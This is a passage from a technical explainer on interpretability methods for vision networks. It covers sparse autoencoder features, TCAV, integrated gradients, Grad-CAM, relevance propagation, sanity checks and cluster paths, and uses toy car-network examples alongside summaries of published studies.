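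The output is a dictionary of unnamed directions and, for each token, a short list of the active ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) describes how such dictionaries go wrong. A single concept can split, so that "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. A general feature can fail to activate where a specialised one does. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate for huskies because a "husky" feature already has. Concepts that usually occur together can also merge into one feature. These problems need not raise the reconstruction error, since x̂ can be accurate however the dictionary divides concepts among features.

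### What appears at each depth

In an early study, Kim and colleagues used linear classifiers to derive concept activation vectors (CAVs) and compared them across the layers of a network. CAVs for colours were accurate throughout, while those for objects and people became more accurate in higher layers.

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) looked for broader categories that ImageNet does not label, such as "mammal", in the convolutional network VGG19. They used gradients to find the part of each activation map that mattered most for the concept, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish those activations from those for other concepts and the background. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. For "mammal", the score was 0.04 in the fifth of VGG19's 16 convolutional layers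 and about 0.8 in the fourteenth.

The receptive field explains part of that rise. According to Araujo and colleagues' formula, an activation in the fifth convolution depends on a patch 24 pixels wide, and one in the fourteenth on a patch 188 pixels wide. Anyone would find it hard to recognise a mammal from a patch of fur 24 pixels wide. The low score means that no single position in the shallow layer is enough to identify a mammal, but the layer may still detect many things that later help to identify one. In the deeper layer, Wang and colleagues also found a neuron that contributed to both "bird" and "car", and their bird classifier responded to car wheels. This resembles the mixture of dogs and cars in InceptionV1.

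*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports the largest study so far of how features vary with depth. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers: one trained on ImageNet's labels, CLIP (trained on images paired with text) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). They described 200 sparse features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture, object, position and "uninterpretable". The annotators grouped similar features and repeatedly checked one another's descriptions.

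The researchers first tested whether sparse features are easier to understand than neurons. For each layer, they mixed displays of features and neurons, 640 in all, and rated them without knowing which was which. A display scored 1 if the rater could interpret it, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if not. Because the researchers might have been too generous, 16 students with no background in the field also rated displays the same way. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

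Many early features fire in only one or two of an image's patches, so the usual display of whole photographs makes it hard to see what they respond to. Once the researchers marked the patches with the highest activation, the early features turned out to be consistently interpretable. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies entirely within one patch. Other early features respond to a fixed row, column or patch, whatever the image shows.

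Colours and lines are common in the early layers, and objects and other meaningful categories become more common with depth. In the sixth layer, one feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The overall pattern was similar in all three models, so it does not depend on training with class labels. The counts don't measure which concepts can be read from a layer, since a concept can remain readable even when few features are devoted to it. This seems to happen with colour, because Kim and colleagues obtained accurate colour CAVs in late layers of a convolutional network.

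Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The researchers say that middle-layer features often represent things that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Poor reconstruction is an unlikely cause, because all the autoencoders met the same limit on reconstruction error. But a dictionary can reconstruct a layer well and still divide it up unhelpfully, and the ratings are not enough to tell whether this happened or the concepts are unfamiliar to people. Either way, a middle-layer explanation is likely to include more features that nobody can name with confidence.

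### How features form and move during training

Finding out how concepts came to be in their layers requires examining a network during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), reaching 72.55% accuracy. They saved copies along the way and trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLS token at every layer of each copy they compared.

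To track a feature, the researchers checked whether the images that activated it in one layer and epoch also activated a similar feature in another layer or epoch. They calculated one correlation by applying the original autoencoder to the other layer's activations and another by finding the best match in that layer's own autoencoder, then kept the higher one. They counted a feature as migrating if the centre of its activity across layers shifted by more than one layer during training.

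Features migrated mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers. The average shift towards earlier layers was at most about 2.5 layers, and no more than about 4% of a layer's features moved deeper at any point. Deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than shallow ones. Features also became more specialised. Among the active features the researchers classified, 70 of 825 (8%) from the first epoch responded mainly to a single class, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) from the last.

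One explanation is that the network first learns to make a distinction near its output and later learns to make it in an earlier layer, so the remaining layers can build on it. But a feature that appears in an earlier layer of the CLS token may have been in the patch tokens all along, with attention now moving it to the CLS token sooner. The study covers one small architecture, and Järve and colleagues leave the patch tokens and repeated training runs to future work.

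### Testing sparse features against labels and random baselines

People easily find a theme in any handful of pictures, so a viewer's high rating is limited evidence that a feature represents a concept. Klotz and colleagues instead compared features from sparse autoencoders with existing labels for 312 attributes in bird photographs, such as "striped breast", and 80 types of object in everyday scenes. The autoencoders had 128 to 4,096 features and took the final CLS token of CLIP or DINOv2 as input.

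For each attribute, the researchers chose the feature whose activity best matched the label, then added features that covered the images it had missed, up to three in all. As controls, they repeated the matching with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than both. But the untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily with its dictionary size, because more features give more chances of a lucky match. The researchers therefore subtracted the untrained score from the trained one.

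Small groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, which fits the idea that a concept can split across several features. The way of choosing the group also mattered. In one set of autoencoders trained on the everyday scenes, groups of up to ten features chosen step by step had F1 scores 0.34 above the untrained baseline when the autoencoder had 256 features, and 0.40 above it when the autoencoder had 2,048. Groups made up of the ten best individual features scored 0.08 and 0.16 above the baseline.

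A feature can match a label without representing the concept. For "sports ball", the four images that activated the matched feature most strongly all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to edit photographs so that ideally only one thing changed. They produced 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one object. They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Features from trained autoencoders did so far more often than those from untrained ones, whose score was close to zero. However, features matched to attributes that the edit should have left unchanged still switched in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

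Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's bird data, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Even the best autoencoders trained on the bird data matched the labels much less well than linear classifiers trained directly on them. The CLS token therefore contained much information about the attributes that the autoencoders did not isolate as features.

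In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a feature can predict its behaviour. They divided photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and had a vision-language model caption each square. For each feature, a language model read the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activated it and guessed the concept. The language model then read captions for ten more photographs, five of which activated the feature, and used its guess to predict the activation in every square. The feature's explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

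The table compares three kinds of autoencoder on patch embeddings from three vision models and three image collections. Each figure is an average over the nine combinations of model and collection. "Variation reproduced" is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs. The monosemanticity score, a measure from earlier research, is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

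| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation reproduced | Explanation score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 50% | 96% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three reconstruct the activations almost equally well, yet their explanation scores differ by a factor of four. The matching pursuit autoencoder ranks first on one of the two interpretability measures and last on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that features are interpretable. The monosemanticity score is the more doubtful of the two, because Klotz and colleagues found that it barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. The explanation score passed a similar check, falling from 0.35 to −0.01 when the researchers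 shuffled the captions among the squares.

### What defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply

Neither evaluation scored ordinary neurons in the same way, so a seemingly low explanation score of 0.35 doesn't show that sparse features are worse than neurons. The annotation study did compare the two, and sparse features did better in every layer. A defender of sparse features can accept that many of them are unclear and still argue that they are a better starting point than neurons.

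The low scores may also come partly from the measuring process, since captions lose visual detail and the grid can cut an object in half. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute a low score to the features alone. But the process can produce high scores. A "water" feature reached 0.88 in a simplified version of the task, which they also gave to 16 people in a survey covering two features. The language model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

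Labels also have gaps. For "orange upperparts", the matched features detected birds with orange plumage, but three of the top four images counted as errors because the orange was on the birds' undersides. The match was low partly because the features detected the colour but not its location, and partly because of how finely the labels divide birds. A feature for something that nobody labelled, such as a vanishing point, receives no credit.

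Some of the autoencoders were also unusual. One had half its features active at once, which is hardly sparse. The sparsest kind in the table had the highest explanation score, but sparsity cannot fully account for the scores, because TopK had fewer active features than the standard kind and still scored lower. The amount of training data may also matter. Chiaburu and colleagues used collections of roughly 4,600 to 20,000 photographs, whereas the annotation study trained its autoencoders on all of ImageNet. On the small bird collection, two of the kinds that Klotz and colleagues tested became worse at reconstructing new images as their dictionaries grew, which suggests overfitting.

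The evidence for middle layers is still mostly human judgement. Klotz and colleagues tested only the final CLS token, and Chiaburu and colleagues did not compare layers. None of these studies used labels or edited photographs to check the features that people found hardest to interpret.

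## Measuring a concept's contribution to a class

A layer can contain a concept that a class score does not use, so finding which concepts matter to a class requires a measurement that connects each concept to the class's logit. Several families of methods provide one, and they can give different numbers for the same concept in the same network without any of them being wrong.

### A wheel, a window and a car

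The differences are easiest to see in an invented network with two concepts and one class:

car = ReLU(wheel + window − 1)

logit = 2 × car

Suppose wheel and window each have an activation of 1 for a photograph. Then car is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the logit is 2. If either part is missing, car and the logit are both 0.

Gradient times activation gives the wheel a score of 2, because its activation is 1 and a slight rise in that activation raises the logit by twice as much. Ablation also gives it 2, because setting the wheel's activation to zero lowers the logit from 2 to 0. The window gets the same scores, so each method's scores add up to 4, although the logit is only 2.

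The two methods agree here, though they disagreed about the neuron that combined green and round. They can differ because gradient times activation assumes that the logit's current rate of change stays constant as the activation falls to zero, while ablation sets the activation to zero and measures the change in the logit.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead divides the logit among the parts. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of everything of interest, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

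attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient of the score with respect to input i along the line)

Here x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. In the car network, with a baseline of zero, wheel and window rise together from 0 to 1. Until both reach 0.5, their sum is below 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gradient is 0. From then on the gradient is 2. The average gradient is 1, so wheel and window get 1 each, and these add up to the logit.

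For any network, the method's attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method divides each small rise in the logit among the inputs at the point where it happens, so it counts nothing twice. Ablation counts 2 units of the logit twice in this network, because they disappear whichever part is removed. The gradient-times-activation scores add up to more than the logit because they leave out the constant −1, which lowers the logit by 2. In a ReLU network without such constants, these scores would also add up to the logit.

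A total that adds up can still hide how the parts work together. Consider a second network in which either part is enough:

car = 1 − ReLU(1 − wheel − window)

The logit is again 2 × car, and the photograph again gives 2. The table compares the two networks.

| Score for each part | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0 |
| Ablating that part alone | 2 | 0 |
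| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1 |

In the second network, car has already reached its maximum, so neither a small change nor the loss of one part affects it. This is why Sundararajan and colleagues object to plain gradients, which can be zero for an input that clearly mattered. But their method, integrated gradients, gives the same result for both networks, while ablation gives different results. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network applies to them.

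The division of credit also depends on the baseline and the path. If the baseline is a photograph with a wheel but no window, integrated gradients in the first network gives all 2 units of credit to the window and none to the wheel. The Shapley value, an alternative from economics, adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect on the score over every possible order. For a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

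For photographs, they used a black image as the baseline and found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. The same calculation works on a hidden layer's activations, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to internal neurons.

### TCAV scores

These methods need an activation to measure, such as a channel. For a concept that a person defines by example, Kim and colleagues developed TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It takes a trained CAV and the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the layer's activations, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

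S = gradient of the class logit · CAV

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. In the first car network, the gradient is (2, 2). If the CAV for "wheel" is (1, 0), then S is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (images of the class with S > 0) ÷ (all images of the class)

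According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 1 means the concept shifts images towards the class, a low score means it shifts them away from it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The score reflects the direction of a concept's effect but not its size. Suppose we add 0.01 × grass to the car logit and test ten photographs of cars. Both parts are visible in eight of them. In the other two, neither is visible, so the ReLU is off and the logit's derivative with respect to wheel is zero. "Wheel" then scores 0.8 and "grass" scores 1.0, although grass has almost no effect on the logit.

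Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and its later version, Inception v3. They confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found biases, including a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". For many of these tests, they trained each CAV against rival concepts rather than random photographs, for example stripes against dots and mesh. A concept passed their check for consistency across retrained CAVs only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

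Retraining does not remove all the instability. In *α-TCAV* (2026), Schnoor, Said and colleagues note that more example photographs make the CAV steadier, but not necessarily the score. If a concept has no real influence, S stays close to zero, and a tiny change in the CAV can switch S from negative to positive for an image. The paper replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that gives 0.5 when S is zero and approaches 0 or 1 as S moves away from zero. The parameter α sets the curve's steepness. With α at 1, "grass" in the example drops from 1.0 to about 0.50, while "wheel" scores 0.88.

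At the last layer, the score can only be 0 or 1. The gradient of a logit there is the class's weights, which are the same for every image, so S has the same sign for all of them.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

TCAV describes a whole class and cannot show where in a photograph the concept lies. Grad-CAM (2017) maps the evidence for a class in one photograph. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure. At a chosen convolutional layer, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every cell of every channel. It averages each channel's gradients over all positions to get that channel's weight, then multiplies each activation map by its channel's weight and adds up the results.

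Averaging the gradients loses nothing at the last convolutional layer of a network like GoogLeNet. A channel's gradient is the same at every position there, so the map shows how much each position added to the logit. Earlier layers have a finer grid, but their gradients vary between positions, so averaging can produce errors. Suppose a channel detects wheels at two of four positions, but only the first wheel affects the logit, so the gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and the map gives both wheels 0.5.

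Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, starts with the logit and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the basic rule in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*:

relevance passed from neuron j to neuron i = (zᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × relevance of j

Here zᵢⱼ is neuron i's activation times the weight that connects it to j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all of j's inputs. A neuron's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above. Under the conservation rule, each neuron passes on exactly what it received, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit.

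In the first car network, the logit passes its relevance of 2 to the car neuron. Wheel and window each contributed 1 to a sum of 2, so each receives half of the car neuron's relevance, or 1. This matches integrated gradients, but only because the rule leaves the constant −1 out of the sum. If the constant counted as a third input, wheel and window would get 2 each and the constant would get −2. Relevance is conserved either way, so conservation alone does not determine how much each input receives.

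Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection, which they illustrate with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

g = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

The two networks always produce the same output, which is 1 when a is 3 and b is 1. But for these inputs, the basic rule gives a relevance of 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The basic rule's inconsistency is a serious fault if the aim is to explain how the output depends on the input. It matters less if the aim is to describe the steps inside a particular network, because the two networks take different steps.

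### Restricting relevance to one concept

An ordinary LRP map combines the relevance of every concept the network used. Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation (CRP) to separate these concepts, treating each channel as one concept. During the backward pass, CRP keeps the relevance of one channel in a chosen layer, sets the relevance of that layer's other channels to zero, and continues down to the pixels. In the car network, keeping only "wheel" passes 1 of the 2 units of relevance down to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the wheel evidence lies, and its total, 1, is the wheel's contribution.

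For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map mostly highlighted the bird's head. CRP found channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but a channel for dots, which were on the torso, contributed most. Achtibat and colleagues named each channel by looking at photographs in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than most active. A polysemantic channel's map still mixes several concepts.

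Another of their examples shows that activation is a poor measure of contribution. In VGG-16, a convolutional network, four channels responded to buttons and keys, and all four were active for both laptops and remote controls. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel contributed little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

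Researchers can test such scores by ablation. In a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, CRP identified channels that detected the watermark's letters. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another. The network became less confident but did not depend on the watermark to recognise the safe. One of the channels also helped it recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting the channel altogether could harm other classes.

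Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) turned this into a systematic test in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They ranked a layer's channels by relevance, switched them off in that order and measured the change in the output. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel off and restoring the most relevant first. Relevance identified the important channels better than activation did, especially in images with several objects. The networks they tested locate objects instead of classifying whole images, but the procedure is the same for a classifier's logit.

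### Adding size and location to CAVs

CRP measures a contribution and locates it, but only for channels. Visual-TCAV, the method that De Santis and colleagues propose, does the same for concepts that a person defines by example. It works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the average activations for random photographs from those for the concept's photographs, then averages over positions. The result is a CAV with one number per channel.
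2. It multiplies each channel's activation map by that number and adds up the maps, keeping only positive values. It rescales the result so that 0 is typical of photographs without the concept and 1 of photographs with it. This is the concept map, which shows where the network detects the concept.
3. It applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations, with a baseline of zero, and keeps the positive attributions. It rescales them so that they total 1 for the class whose logit rose most above the baseline, and proportionally less for other classes. It then weights each channel by the CAV and each position by the concept map, and adds up the results.

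In the car network, integrated gradients assigns the wheel and the window 1 each, or 0.5 each after rescaling. If the wheel CAV is (1, 0) and the concept map is 1, the wheel's attribution is 0.5, or half the evidence for the car. If the CAV also gives the window a weight of 0.5, the attribution rises to 0.75. If the window CAV likewise gives the wheel a weight of 0.5, its attribution is also 0.75, and the two total 1.5. Attributions for different concepts can therefore overlap, and De Santis and colleagues warn against adding them up.

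A network misclassified a photograph of an ox as a Dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the Dalmatian logit. TCAV could not have provided this figure, because it does not measure the size of a concept's effect and describes only whole classes, not individual images.

De Santis and colleagues compared Visual-TCAV and TCAV on small networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a letter tag (C for cucumber, T for taxi and Z for zebra) to between 0% and 100% of the training images. To test whether each network relied on the tags, they gave it images with the wrong tags and checked whether its accuracy fell. Visual-TCAV's attributions followed these changes in accuracy. For example, the attribution for the cucumber itself fell as the networks came to rely on the T tag. In the networks trained with tags, TCAV gave high scores to both the objects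 and the tags, so its scores didn't show which mattered more.

In the same experiment, the network trained with 100% tagged images classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly assigned the Z tag almost no contribution, but it could not show that the network was relying on the absence of the other two tags, because it counts only positive contributions from active channels. De Santis and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. They expect concept maps to be less reliable in vision transformers, where attention mixes information from different parts of the image.

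### Evidence for a class and evidence over a rival

All these scores measure a concept's contribution to a single logit. In the apple example, roundness added most to the Granny Smith logit but little to its lead over tennis ball. A concept can even raise a class's logit while reducing its lead over another class. Suppose the car network also has a bicycle class, with a logit of 1.5 × wheel. For the photograph, the car logit is 2 and the bicycle logit is 1.5, so car leads by 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the wheel 1 for car and 1.5 for bicycle, so the wheel reduces car's lead by 0.5. The window gets 1 for car and 0 for bicycle, so it increases the lead by 1. These two effects add up to the lead of 0.5.

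*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) groups Grad-CAM with methods that answer "Why P?", where P is the predicted class. Taking the gradient of a class's softmax probability instead of its logit contrasts the class with all its rivals at once. This gradient is proportional to the class's logit gradient minus the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities, so likely rivals count most. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) accepts that a method that works this way gives a weighted contrast. But it cautions that the original tests scored explanations by their effect on the probability, which made it fairly obvious that a method based on the probability would win.

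Contrasting classes matters more for LRP than for most methods. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied a common version of LRP, which counts only positive weights in all layers after the first, to a photograph of zebras and elephants. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same, with both animals highlighted. Nearly the same neurons receive relevance whichever class the backward pass starts from, because these are the neurons that were active for the photograph.

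Their contrastive version makes two maps and subtracts one from the other:

contrastive relevance = max(0, relevance for the class − relevance for its opposite)

To build the opposite of "zebra", they divide the zebra logit equally among all the other classes and propagate those shares back through the network. In the car network, propagating back from car gives the wheel and the window a relevance of 1 each. Propagating the same 2 units back from bicycle, the only other class, gives the wheel 2 and the window 0. Subtracting the bicycle values from the car values leaves −1 for the wheel and 1 for the window. Negative values are set to zero, so only the window remains. In the photographs, this method produced a zebra map that showed only zebras and an elephant map that showed only elephants.

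Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps for similar classes still look alike. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) study two similar classes, the Alaskan Malamute and the Siberian husky. They first explained each breed separately with six concepts from a middle layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, here trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Both sets of concepts showed the noses, eyes, ears and fur of very similar dogs. When they joined one crop for each Malamute concept into a single image, the network gave "Malamute" a probability of only 0.14 and ranked "Eskimo dog" higher.

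They then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that supported one breed from those that supported the other. They kept only the activations on the Malamute side, weighted them by their distance from the boundary, and again extracted six concepts. These included dog feet on grass, grass, and what looked like the tops of human heads. The image made from these crops gave "Malamute" a probability of 0.50.

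Grass and people are not parts of a dog, so Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the human clue directly. They pasted a person into the corner of 60 photographs that the network had classified as huskies, and used a black patch as a control.

| Average probability | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black patch added | 0.342 | 0.189 |

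Adding the person to the image eliminated the husky class's lead, while adding the patch did not. This result supports the explanation, but the researchers had cut the person out of a photograph that the network classified as a Malamute, so the crop may have carried other clues. They did not test grass in the same way.

They also tested the direction between classes on many other pairs by moving one class's activations towards the other's. In the attack-resistant ResNet-50, the prediction switched to the second class, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 79.5% of pairs, compared with 34.3% in an ordinary ResNet-50. A direction that separates two classes' activations therefore often fails to control the choice between them.

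### Tests with random weights

A saliency map that highlights the right object looks convincing even if it depends little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, from the top layer down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

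Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which resembles the plain gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the attributions changed, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the attributions did depend on the learned weights.

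LRP did worse in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which tested eight methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. All except DeepLIFT gave explanations that did not depend on the weights of later layers. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' near-identical maps for zebras and elephants, but it doesn't show that every version of CRP has this flaw. A rule that counts only positive weights cannot produce negative relevance, so the laptop and remote-control scores must come from a rule that keeps some negative weights. Those scores did depend on the class.

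*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of random-weight tests also depend on the task and the images. When the researchers built images from several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. It may therefore have failed the original test partly because each photograph contained just one prominent object, which almost any map would highlight.

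Ablation gives another ranking. Gu and colleagues covered the 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of each map and measured how far the correct class's activation fell. In VGG-16, the drop was 0.08 for a random patch, 0.37 for LRP, up to 0.39 for contrastive LRP and 0.45 for guided backpropagation, which did best despite failing the random-weight tests. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how such methods can find regions that matter when covered without depending on the learned weights. In a photograph with one main object, covering part of the object will usually lower the correct class's activation, so a map can score well on this test without containing any information about the class.

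### Tests with known answers

A stronger test uses networks whose reliance on each concept is already known. Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with some of the captions wrong. They then tested the networks without captions to see whether each had relied on the image or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for the same networks, including maps from integrated gradients, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

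Achtibat and colleagues found something similar with two networks, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. They showed explanations to five groups of 25 people, using a different method for each group, and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
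| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The people who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence. These studies tested how well people read pixel maps, not whether the underlying attributions were correct, but they suggest that attributions are more useful when they refer to concepts.

TCAV did well with captions, but not in every setting. In a larger test than the tag experiment, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*) trained 16 classifiers of skin photographs, each to detect one visual concept, such as pigmentation. For each classifier, the training images with high and low levels of its concept were closely matched on six other concepts. TCAV passed if it ranked the right concept first often enough, which it did for 11 of the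 12 convolutional networks and none of the four vision transformers. A rival method passed for all 16 classifiers. It used an image generator to raise or lower one concept and measured the change in the logit.

As a control, the researchers trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn. TCAV's largest effect for this classifier was still 83% of the typical value for genuine melanoma classifiers. The shuffled classifier's logits hardly varied from image to image, but TCAV counts tiny effects as much as large ones. The image-editing method's largest effect was only 2% of the typical value, but this rose to 47% when the researchers adjusted for how much each classifier's logits varied. With that adjustment, the image-editing method also found apparent effects in the shuffled classifier.

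Known answers can also be wrong. In an earlier attempt, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a "blue-whitish veil", a feature of some melanomas. The veil was so rare that the two groups of training images barely differed in it, and they differed much more in their blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned the blood vessels instead. Image editing indicated this and therefore failed the test. TCAV passed because its example photographs came from the same labels and had the same flaw.

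## Clusters and their links from layer to layer

A score that connects a concept to a class doesn't show how the network built that concept from earlier ones. Olah and colleagues worked this out for a few neurons by reading the weights. Other researchers group a layer's activations into clusters and trace those clusters through later layers, either for whole images or for regions within them.

### Cluster paths

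In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) assign each image to one cluster per layer. They run training images through a trained network, record the activations at a few chosen layers, and apply k-means clustering to each layer separately. K-means divides the activation vectors into a fixed number of groups, with each vector in the group whose average, or centroid, is nearest. For a new image, they find the nearest centroid at each chosen layer and record its number. An image nearest to centroid 2 in the first chosen layer, 5 in the second and 1 in the third has the path 2→5→1.

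The assumption is that a network treats two images similarly if they follow the same path. A path is only a string of numbers, so a person has to look at the images that share it and work out what they have in common. More clusters capture finer differences, but the number of possible paths is the product of the cluster counts of the layers, so four layers with five clusters each allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 paths.

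One of the paper's measures is purity, the share of a path's images that belong to its most common class. A path with 90 cats and 10 dogs has a purity of 0.9, and one with 6 cats and 4 dogs has a purity of 0.6. Weighted purity averages the purity of all paths, weighting each by its number of images, which gives (90 + 6) ÷ 110 = 0.87 for these two.

The researchers also measure how well a path predicts the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. They encode each path as zeros and ones. With three clusters per layer, 0→2→1 becomes 1,0,0 then 0,0,1 then 0,1,0. They then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's output class from this code, and call the share of correct predictions faithfulness. This is a weaker property than the faithfulness of a circuit, because the researchers never remove parts of the network to see whether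 the rest can still perform the task.

### Cats, dogs and coloured patches

To test the method on a network with a known shortcut, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used the 32×32-pixel images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They pasted a coloured 8×8-pixel square at a random position in each image. In 90% of the images, the square was red for a cat or blue for a dog. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 96.5% accuracy on similar test images. When they randomised the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, so the network had learned to use the square's colour and had learned almost nothing about the animals.

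They then clustered the activations of 10,000 images at four layers, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. Of the 24 possible paths through these clusters, all but three of the images followed one of just three.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed, about 80 to 90 of each colour |

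The exceptions also fit the colour pattern. At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path had blue patches, so they were grouped with the dogs.

Weighted purity was 0.96 on the normal test images and 0.54 on the randomised ones, almost the same as the accuracies. This is expected because the last of the four layers is the network's output, so the paths split the images largely by predicted class. The purity figures therefore add little to the accuracies, and the patch colour column is the informative one in the table.

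The table also shows how the number of clusters affects the result. In the first three layers, images with unusual colours share their clusters with the red ones and separate from them only at the output, so the clusters in the middle layers distinguish only blue from everything else. The middle layers probably kept red apart to some extent, but two clusters were too few to show it. The researchers looked up the 75 training images with the closest activations to each test image, and in every layer, more than 90% of the neighbours of images with red patches also had red patches.

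### Why a path is a correlation

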